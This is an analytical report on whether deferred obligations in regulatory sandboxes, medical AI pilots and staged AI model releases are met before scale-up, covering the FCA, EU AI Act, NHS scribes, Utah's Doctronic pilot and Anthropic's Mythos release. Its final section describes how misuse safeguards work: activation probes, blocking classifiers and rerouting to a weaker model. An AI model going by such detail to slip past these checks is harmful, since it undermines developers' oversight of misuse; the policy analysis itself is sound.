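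Firms also can't defer every obligation during a test. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) explains that sandbox firms must meet the same basic "threshold conditions" as other applicants, although the FCA assesses these in proportion to the planned test. Many of the firms that wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests couldn't meet the initial requirements for an insurer. The FCA did not let them start underwriting and meet the requirements later, but they could sell policies that an established insurer underwrote.

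If a large bank already has every permission its product needs, the FCA has no restrictions to lift, so the bank can offer the product to all its customers under the ordinary rules after the test. Some large firms have done this.

### What the FCA counted

In the first two rounds of its sandbox, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had tested their products or were testing them. The other nine couldn't, for reasons such as failing to reach an agreement with a partner.

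Three-quarters of the firms accepted in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those, or about 68% of all the firms accepted, were continuing towards a wider launch. Some of these firms may never have launched.

The FCA gave no figure for the result that matters most here, the share of firms with a restricted authorisation that went on to secure a full one. It wrote only that "the majority" had, which could mean 51% or 95%. It did not say how many had applied unsuccessfully, how many had given up, or what the successful firms had to fix first. A few refusals would have been good evidence that the FCA was willing to withhold full authorisation.

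The FCA reported that all tests had kept to its standard safeguards. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. Both facts are reassuring about the tests, but they don't cover what happened after the firms left the sandbox.

One completed exit is fairly well documented, that of Laka, a bicycle insurer that charges customers at the end of each month according to other customers' claims. For its sandbox test, Laka capped the monthly premium to protect customers from unlimited bills. By April 2019 it had unrestricted authorisation and was selling on a larger scale. Its authorisation requirements count as "met before scale-up", though the FCA chose the example to illustrate its success.

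The FCA also found that about three-quarters of the 24 firms that tested in the first round were still active in Britain roughly two years later, against 57% of the applicants it had turned down. Since the FCA selects firms partly for being ready to test, the ones it accepted would probably have survived more often anyway.

The FCA had accepted 172 firms by the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report, which is enough for a useful count of exits. But its regular statistics, in the FCA's *Theme 4* (2026), cover applications and the reasons for declining them, not exits. They show that the sandbox has become much harder to enter. In the year to March 2026 the FCA accepted only 10% of 142 applications, and it gave priority to firms that could move quickly towards authorisation. If it published exit figures for these firms, a high success rate would partly reflect how it had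 selected them.

Deloitte and Innovate Finance, an industry body, surveyed early users of the FCA's sandbox. These firms broadly supported it but wanted more clarity about the point of exit, according to FF News' *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms*.

### New Zealand's six firms

New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA) started a pilot sandbox in December 2024. The FMA received 24 expressions of interest, interviewed nine firms and admitted six (Libatique, 2026, *FMA draws on sandbox lessons to build a two-year fintech plan*). After 17 months, only one of the six had publicly reached the market.

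It isn't clear which firm received the pilot's first exemption and licence. *Frustration With Uncertainty, Cost* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that ECDD Holdings, which issues a digital token tied to the New Zealand dollar, received them in December 2025. But the exemption that the Financial Markets Authority (FMA) published that month went to another participant, Homeshare.

If the firm was ECDD, its launch hasn't led to much. In March 2026 the FMA declared that the token was not a financial product, which took it outside the rules for such products. ECDD's parent company then reportedly put the token business up for sale and had not found a buyer by late May.

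In a March press release, the FMA (2026) had described the pilot more favourably, saying that four of the six firms had "identified a pathway to market". By that measure the pilot's success rate was 67%, compared with 17% if we count launches. The British figure of 90% has the same weakness because it counts firms "continuing toward" a launch.

Homeshare better illustrates how a regulator can limit a deferral. The company lets people buy shares in a rented house. The FMA's *Financial Markets Conduct (Homeshare) Exemption Notice 2025* (2025) exempts it from the usual disclosure rules and from having a licensed supervisor, an independent custodian and audited accounts. In return, each house can cost at most NZ$1 million, and an ordinary investor can put in no more than NZ$50,000 per house and NZ$100,000 overall. The exemption covers only the first ten successful offers and expires on 30 November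 2027. Investors can therefore have at most about NZ$10 million in houses bought under the relaxed rules, and Homeshare would have to comply fully or get a new exemption to make an eleventh offer.

Those limits don't help people who have already invested, because they can't redeem their shares. They can try to sell them to one another on Homeshare's platform, but some may still own part of a house when the exemption runs out. The FMA makes Homeshare explain to investors how it would wind up the scheme if its licence did not continue. The FMA's *Sandbox initiative OIA response* records that applicants also had to say how they would protect customers from losses if the regulator refused them permission after testing. Asking this at the start will make it easier for a regulator to refuse at the end, because closing the firm would do less damage.

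The FMA's chief executive, Samantha Barrass, said that participants were frustrated by uncertainty, cost and the "steep transition to full licensing". This alone doesn't show that the requirements are too strict, since firms would also complain about appropriate ones. But the FMA concluded that some licensing rules were designed for established companies and suit start-ups poorly. It now plans an "on-ramp" licence, with restrictions that it can remove as a firm grows.

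In Britain, HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* proposes letting firms begin operating under close oversight while they work towards full authorisation. This would require a new law. Provisional licences could replace one large approval with several smaller ones, much as California's permits do for driverless cars. How much protection they give would depend on what firms had to show at each approval.

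### Two studies of funding

Economists have studied the British sandbox with more care than the regulator's own statistics allow, but they asked whether it helps firms to succeed.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares firms that had already entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that entered later. This was possible because firms entered in batches, about six months apart. The FCA chose both groups, so comparing them reduces the bias from its tendency to pick promising firms. The analysis covered 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019.

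After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than those still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 for an average-sized deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from a base of 6.1%. Cornelli and colleagues also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 outsiders of similar age, industry and location, and again found an increase in capital of about 15%.

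The 15% estimate is less certain than the finding that firms raised money more often. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters. To include those quarters, the main analysis added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends on whether amounts are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Estimates from other statistical methods were also positive, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

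Funding rose within the first few months, when many tests had barely finished, and the effect faded after about two years. This timing suggests that investors responded mainly to the FCA's decision to admit a firm. Cornelli and colleagues similarly concluded that admission acts as a certificate of quality. The FCA now discourages applications from firms seeking an endorsement, but investors may still treat admission as one.

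Hellmann and colleagues were more sceptical that the sandbox helped participants. They matched each sandbox start-up with an outsider founded in the same year and industry, and compared each pair before and after the sandbox firm entered. Sandbox firms did better than their matches, but the researchers found no evidence that their performance improved after taking part. This suggests that the FCA admitted stronger firms, or that stronger firms applied. But the fundraising comparison had only 38 pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

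Researchers found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, its largest effect on growth may be among companies that never took part in a supervised test.

Neither study measured whether firms met their safety conditions. If the FCA lifted a lender's restrictions too early and the lender then sold unsuitable loans to thousands of people, it might still raise a lot of money and hire more staff, and it would count as a success in both studies. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that it was too soon to assess the sandbox's effects on consumers or financial stability. To answer the safety question, researchers would need to know which conditions each firm still had to meet when it left, how many customers it gained afterwards, and how many of them came to harm.

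### What the EU requires of AI sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join an AI sandbox. A company can use one to develop and test a system before putting it on the market, under a plan it agrees on with the authority in charge.

Under Article 57 of the Act, the authority must write an exit report on what the company did, the results, and what it learned. The company can use the report as evidence in its conformity assessment, the check that a "high-risk" system must pass before sale. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Assessors must count the report in the company's favour, but it doesn't replace the assessment.

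On paper, the Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before scale-up, but for many of them the developer carries out the assessment itself. A company could leave a sandbox, where an outside authority supervised it, and then assess its own compliance when it scales up. Outsiders may find it hard to check the result, because an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

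The company remains liable for any damage that its test causes to other people. But if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act during the test. This seems sensible, because the company can experiment without fearing a fine for an honest mistake, and anybody it injures can still seek compensation. The authority can suspend a test if the company can't adequately reduce a serious risk.

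Article 60 lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need approval for a testing plan, but if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard what the system decides. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The US rules for federal AI pilots, by comparison, set no maximum length.

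### The duties that moved

Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Systems for uses such as recruitment, credit decisions and border control now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the deadlines moved because the technical standards, the assessment system and the official guidelines were not ready. Companies would have struggled to prove that they met requirements whose details were still missing.

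But the delay also lets firms that leave a sandbox in the meantime sell their products without a conformity assessment. A company that finishes testing a recruitment tool in January 2027 can put it on sale at once, about 11 months before the law requires the assessment that its exit report would support.

A company might never have to meet the postponed duties. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

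These obligations count as "changed". The amending law loosened some rules but also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the law did.

### Utah's agreements and Britain's AI Airlock

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company that wants to try out an AI product. The agreement specifies who may use the product, what safeguards the company must have, and what relief the company gets, such as lower fines or time to correct violations before any penalty. Rules that the agreement doesn't mention still apply.

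As enacted, Utah's law allowed agreements of up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length. When an agreement expires, the ordinary rules automatically apply again, so a company that has fallen behind loses its relief. But a company can leave either because it now complies or because the state has changed the rule, since the state office also uses the trials to advise legislators on new laws. Utah has used such an agreement for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

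Britain's AI Airlock, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs for medical devices that use AI, is a different kind of sandbox. The MHRA uses it to find out how well existing regulation works for these devices and where it needs to change. Completing the programme doesn't give a developer permission to sell anything.

The first phase of the AI Airlock produced four case studies and ended in March 2025 (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). The second phase involved seven more technologies, including software for writing clinical notes, and ran until March 2026 (MHRA, *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). In that phase, the regulator helped choose the questions and advised on methods, but the developers did all the testing and analysis themselves (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*).

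The projects in the 11 case studies have ended, but the developers still have to meet the ordinary rules before selling their devices. A favourable case study doesn't mean the regulator has found the device safe. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the MHRA has opened a third phase to academics as well as manufacturers. It has also used the first two phases to recommend changes to the regulations, so some developers may eventually have to meet different requirements from the ones they tested against.

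## Are safety conditions met before clinical AI spreads?

The ordinary rules that await a developer after the AI Airlock come in three layers, and different people are responsible for each.

The first layer of safety conditions is product approval. In Britain, the maker of a low-risk (Class I) medical device declares its own compliance, while riskier devices need approval from an outside body, as *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* explains. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients.

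The second layer is a safety case at each hospital. Software that works well in one hospital can be dangerous in another, for example because staff use it differently or it connects to a different record system. England's National Health Service (NHS) therefore has two standards. The manufacturer writes a safety case for the product under DCB0129 and can reuse it for every customer. Each organisation that deploys the product writes its own under DCB0160.

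The third layer is evidence from use, such as whether patients do better and which errors occur. Health services usually defer this layer, and often they have to, because some of the evidence doesn't exist until people use the product. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to adopt, defers it openly. Its early recommendations let hospitals use some technologies while they gather the evidence for a final decision.

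Many American devices have no such arrangement. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* summarizes the evidence in its title. A company that receives accelerated approval for a medicine must run a confirmatory trial, but the maker of a cleared device usually has no comparable obligation or deadline.

Hospitals are not supposed to defer their safety case. English NHS organisations must have the manufacturer's safety case before they buy a digital tool, and their own before they deploy it.

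### Missing safety cases in England

Most of them appear to do so anyway. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and regional planning boards in England. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those tools had the two safety cases. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a number of tools, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments, which is appropriate because each hospital needs its own assessment.

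| Safety cases held | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The median organisation had both documents for 26% of its tools, a little better than the overall figures suggest. Thirteen organisations, including one trust with 50 tools, had both for every tool they reported, so full compliance is possible.

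The study estimates that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented safety assurance. Organisations reported only 5,982 of these, and the rest are extrapolated for organisations that gave incomplete answers. The total may well be too low, since some of these organisations said they had no central register of their systems.

The figures cover all kinds of digital tools, and the study doesn't separate AI from the rest. It also can't show when the 1,612 compliant deployments got their documents. Some hospitals may have written them after the software went live, so at most 17% met the obligation before deployment.

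A tool may be safe even if its safety case is missing. One trust told the researchers that suppliers should provide the manufacturer's document by default, but that it kept no record of these documents. Another had started its clinical safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A council of clinical safety officers, the staff who carry out these assessments, has argued that old systems with no history of problems are probably lower risk.

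Oskrochi and colleagues are more worried about old software. They cite QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator that gave wrong results in one record system for seven years, affecting at least 260,000 people. The example shows that a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have caught it. Some safety cases are little more than lightly edited templates, and clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the documents that hospitals did have.

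The law requires a hospital to complete a safety case before it uses a tool, but nobody outside the hospital monitors compliance. The organisation that wants to use the tool also decides whether it has done the paperwork. If it hasn't, nothing happens unless a patient is hurt or a researcher asks.

### AI scribes and the 2025 warning

AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the medical note or a letter to the patient. They spread through English health care before most had met the NHS's conditions.

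In June 2025, NHS England, which then ran the health service, told organisations to stop using tools that did not comply. According to Tech Monitor, its national chief clinical information officer wrote in a letter that several non-compliant products were still in widespread use. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors, any tool that summarised consultations had to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, and the organisation using it had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment first. Patient Safety Learning reported that the letter warned that the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for non-compliant tools.

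Few doctors seem to have stopped using scribes because of the letter. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 general practitioners (GPs) after it was sent. Of these, 40% were using a scribe and 23% had used one in the past. Only 12 of the 136 past users gave an official request to stop as a reason. Current users turned the scribe on in 60% of their consultations on average, so if they see about as many patients as other GPs do, scribes were used in roughly a quarter of all the respondents' consultations.

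An earlier survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using scribes in August 2025. The rise to 40% probably overstates the growth because the two surveys recruited doctors differently, and GPs who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. But neither survey suggests that the letter brought use close to zero.

One reason may be that hospitals and practices often didn't make the decision to adopt the software, and an organisation can't write a safety case for software it doesn't know its doctors are using. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 63% of current users said they had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% said their practice had commissioned it.

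Doctors who wanted to comply would also have struggled to find a suitable product. In November 2025, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on the market. Nine claimed Class I status, but the paper could confirm only six of those on the regulator's register. A few popular products account for most scribe use, so the 95% of products not confirmed as registered don't necessarily account for 95% of use.

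### How the condition changed

NHS England then tried to make compliance easier to check. In October 2025 it invited suppliers to join a national registry that required Class I status and a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital technology, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reported that the registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers.

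Suppliers certify their own compliance. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that officials check only that an application is complete, and that the NHS doesn't endorse any listed supplier. The guidance is stricter about pilots than the US government's AI rules are. Suppliers must still comply during a pilot, which can last at most four months and must not be used to avoid the requirements.

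But NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* noted in May 2026 that national planning guidance directed organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". On the same page, NHS England promised example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027. Hospitals were therefore under pressure to adopt scribes before they had templates to help them do so safely.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, used *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) to settle which of these products are medical devices. According to a joint letter published as NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), products intended to support diagnosis or treatment are still medical devices, but some that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are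 not.

Thirteen months after NHS England told doctors to stop using unregistered tools, many of those tools no longer had to register as Class I devices. That obligation therefore counts as "changed" for the simpler scribes.

The Royal College of Physicians objected, arguing that a scribe makes judgements about what matters when it summarises a consultation, and that the new test depends too much on what the manufacturer says the product is for. Two nearly identical products could face different rules because of their marketing. The survey by Derksen and colleagues gives some support to this concern. Of the 216 current users who described how they used their scribe, 20 (9%) mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses.

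Still, the change may have reduced patients' protection less than the College fears. Class I status rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, so it was never strong evidence that a scribe was accurate. Hospitals still have to write a safety case, which would catch more of the problems that matter locally. Nobody seems to have counted how many have done so for their scribes. Oskrochi and colleagues didn't ask about scribes separately or cover general practice.

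The rules may soon change again. In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

### Have the scribes hurt anyone?

There is good evidence that AI scribes make mistakes, but much less on how often those mistakes harm patients. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 of 141 users (32%) reported that errors occurred often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors whose implications they rated as significant to critical. Doctors can correct errors they notice before saving a note, so these figures may include errors that never reached a patient's record. Users viewed the scribe favourably overall, and 55% rated its notes as better than standard ones.

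Some errors get past the doctor. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into scribes after patients told its local branches about mistakes in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of the cases. A test had found no demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, but the scribe left out the word "null" and the patient was told they had it. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had advised a patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

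The first case was itself harmful, because somebody received a frightening diagnosis that was wrong. The other errors could have led to harm, but Stanciuc doesn't report whether they did. The cases come from patients who noticed and complained, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are. Doctors also made mistakes when they typed their own notes, so the useful comparison would be error rates with and without a scribe.

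That comparison belongs to the third layer, which lags well behind adoption. An NHS England-sponsored study found that scribes shortened appointments by 8% and let emergency departments see 13% more patients per shift. These are real benefits, but they aren't evidence of accuracy. Shand and Morris wrote in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (February 2026) that robust evidence on what the tools deliver was still surprisingly limited. Both researchers are part of a national evaluation that published the plan for its second phase only in October, in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026). By then, Stanciuc reported, 27 different scribes were in use across the English health service.

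### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been more careful with its AI scribe than with its troubled record system. VA is piloting the scribe and classes it as high-impact AI, so it has applied the safeguards that federal rules require for such systems.

VA has also given all its staff access to two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. Clinicians use these tools for much the same work as the scribe. Staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal library, and inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. But VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so none of the required safeguards applied to them, although the limited pilot had those safeguards.

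According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA leaders told inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors reasonably rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. One leader said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level".

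The safeguards that VA reported as complete in April 2026 for its deployed high-impact uses therefore don't cover the chat tools. Treating Copilot as an office assistant is hard to justify when doctors use it to write patient notes.

The inspectors did not find that the chat tools had harmed any patient. They searched VA's system for reporting safety incidents, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI, staff could not identify which notes a chat tool had helped to write, and an employee reporting a wrong dose might not know that AI was involved. Even if the tools were causing a few hundred errors a year, the search could easily have found no mention of AI.

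The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes to suggest what VA might be missing. The study found a hallucination (made-up content) rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those hallucinations were judged serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. VA's tools and prompts may do better or worse.

The inspectors first warned VA in January 2026, in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA has since brought its patient safety centre into decisions about AI and plans to add AI to the reporting system. It agreed, in one case only in principle, to three recommendations on defining permitted uses, considering whether to apply the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and monitoring incidents. It aims to complete all three by April 2027, about 15 months after the first warning. The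 chat tools stay in use until then, and the obligation is "unresolved".

### Recalls of AI devices

AI scribes and chat tools mostly fall outside medical device law. Products the law covers have at least been reviewed by a regulator, and their makers must deal with defects publicly.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 of the recalls.

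The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices whose summaries reported none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of similar devices without it would. The plausible range for the ratio is wide, from 1.6 to 4.7, because only 60 devices had recalls.

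This is the best evidence in this area that skipping clinical work beforehand leads to problems later. A newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical performance was one of the strongest predictors of a recall, though it presumably covers many of the same devices.

This is only a correlation, however. Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, and some may have validated a device without mentioning it in the summary. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Or their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can discover a fault. The analysis did not adjust for sales.

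A recall means that the company found a defect worth correcting, sometimes before anybody was hurt, so it doesn't by itself demonstrate harm. The study did not count injuries. A device with no recalls might be safe, or it might have defects that nobody looked hard enough to find.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Many of the defects were presumably there from the start, and a clinical test before sale might have found some of them. When the study ended, 108 recalls (59%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

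### TEMPO

The FDA is piloting the use of some digital devices before it authorises them. The pilot, TEMPO, was announced on 5 December 2025 and covers devices that help people manage certain chronic diseases. A participating manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce some of its requirements, including authorisation before sale. According to Mondaq, these requirements also include the rules on experimental devices and on informed consent and ethical review in research. In return, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs in real use and share the data with the agency.

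The exemption applies only when patients get the device through ACCESS, a payment scheme run by the innovation centre of Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes. Under TEMPO, a company would still need authorisation to sell the device more widely. The FDA expects to admit only about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and will screen out devices that could pose a serious risk, as ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* explains. The limit on manufacturers doesn't cap the number of patients, so one popular device could still reach a great many.

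ArentFox Schiff also noted that the FDA had not specified how much evidence a device needs to enter TEMPO, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety work the agency is deferring. TEMPO mostly postpones paperwork if the FDA admits only devices backed by good trials, but if it admits devices with little evidence, their first real test will be on patients in the scheme.

The FDA has named participants but does not appear to have published any results. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the companies are delivering the data, or whether the FDA would make a company withdraw its device if the data were poor.

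### Utah's numbered stages

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has much clearer stages. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that questions patients who want to renew a prescription and decides whether to recommend the renewal. The state relaxed some of its rules for Doctronic under the kind of agreement described in the previous section.

The 12-month pilot has three phases, according to Healthesystems. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every case after the AI's decision takes effect. After that, doctors check only a sample, which Fortune (2026) put at 10%.

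The sources disagree about what the 250 refers to. Healthesystems and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describe it as the first 250 patients, and Fortune as the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. With ten categories, Fortune's version would require 2,500 reviews instead of 250. It would also be much safer, because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well might still make mistakes with antidepressants.

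Even if doctors reviewed 250 cases in the first phase and found no serious errors, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. This means that in about six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed the prescription and the doctor would not. These disagreements aren't harms, because the doctor decided before the prescription reached a pharmacy and may sometimes have just wanted to see the patient or order a blood test first.

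The same rate would matter more in the third phase. Of 20,000 requests, the AI would renew 14,400, and doctors would have objected to about 1,300 of them. A 10% check would catch around 130, after the patients had their prescriptions. Reviewing 250 cases is therefore not enough to justify moving to the next phase. The state also needs to decide how often doctors must agree with the AI, and which kinds of disagreement are serious enough to stop it.

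The first results come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, whose employer wants to reach the next phase. The company must send the state monthly reports on the requests and the doctors' decisions. The state has also begun an independent review, which should show whether outside doctors would have agreed as often.

So far the company has kept to the stages. When Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot after those first five months, it was still in phase one and doctors were still approving every renewal. That is slow for a product that was meant to reach tens of thousands of patients in a year, which suggests the limit is having an effect. Because the pilot hasn't scaled, it is too early to tell whether its obligations will be met before scale-up.

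Utah was also still working out one of the conditions. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is responsible for the agreement, examined whether to require that the AI have access to a patient's existing medical records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Without them, the AI may not know about a diagnosis or another drug that the patient forgets to mention. Phase one is the right time to settle this, because a doctor still sees each renewal before the patient gets the medicine.

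## When AI companies release a model in stages, are the missing safeguards ready before general release?

Doctronic agreed on the phases of its pilot with the state of Utah, but an AI company that releases a new model in stages usually sets the stages itself and decides when to move to the next one.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a few users and later to more. Between stages, it often still has to finish the safeguards, the measures that prevent or detect misuse. The best documented example is Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos models in 2026. Anthropic had safeguards running when it opened the model to the public, but US officials doubted they were strong enough, and an export-control order took the model offline three days after the public release.

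### What the interval is for

A model that can find flaws in software is useful to both the software's owners and people who want to break into it. If the owners get the model first, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers have the same tool. Meanwhile, the developer can build and test safeguards.

The head start doesn't last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If a developer waits for perfect protection, attackers may already have an equally good model from elsewhere. This is a real argument for moving quickly, but every developer can make it about its competitors.

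OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a much smaller version first. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. During those nine months, OpenAI mainly watched for misuse and let outside researchers study the risks. It hadn't promised to build any particular safeguard in that time, so there is no deferred obligation to classify. It also let anyone download the model, so it couldn't withdraw GPT-2 if it had misjudged the risks. Most of today's leading models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch them off.

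### One condition, worded three ways

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better than earlier ones at attacking software. In one test, the company asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

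Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic hoped to offer models as capable as Claude Mythos to everyone once it had better safeguards, but it worded that condition differently in three statements. In April, it said it needed to "make progress in developing" safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). On 2 June, it said it needed "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber abilities. On 9 June, when it launched the public version, it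 said it had required safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" and that its safeguards were now robust enough.

The April condition was easy to satisfy because almost any work on safeguards counts as progress. To its credit, when the company claimed to have kept its promise, it described the promise as reliably preventing misuse, which is much harder. But no version of the promise included a number, a named test or an outside judge.

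On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards it needed. It released the model a week later. The company can't have built the safeguards in that week, because outsiders had been attacking a very similar set for some time, and it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. It may have meant on 2 June that the safeguards weren't finished, but it published no criterion that they met on 9 June but not on 2 June.

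The promise also went beyond the company's formal safety framework. Anthropic placed the new model in the lower of the framework's two cyber-risk tiers and said it had chosen to deploy the additional safeguards.

### How the safeguards work

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had the new safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners.

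Whenever someone uses Fable 5, a small program called a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful cyber request. If the probe flags something, a separate AI system called a classifier examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block the request. Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told about the switch. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and work on building advanced AI models. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

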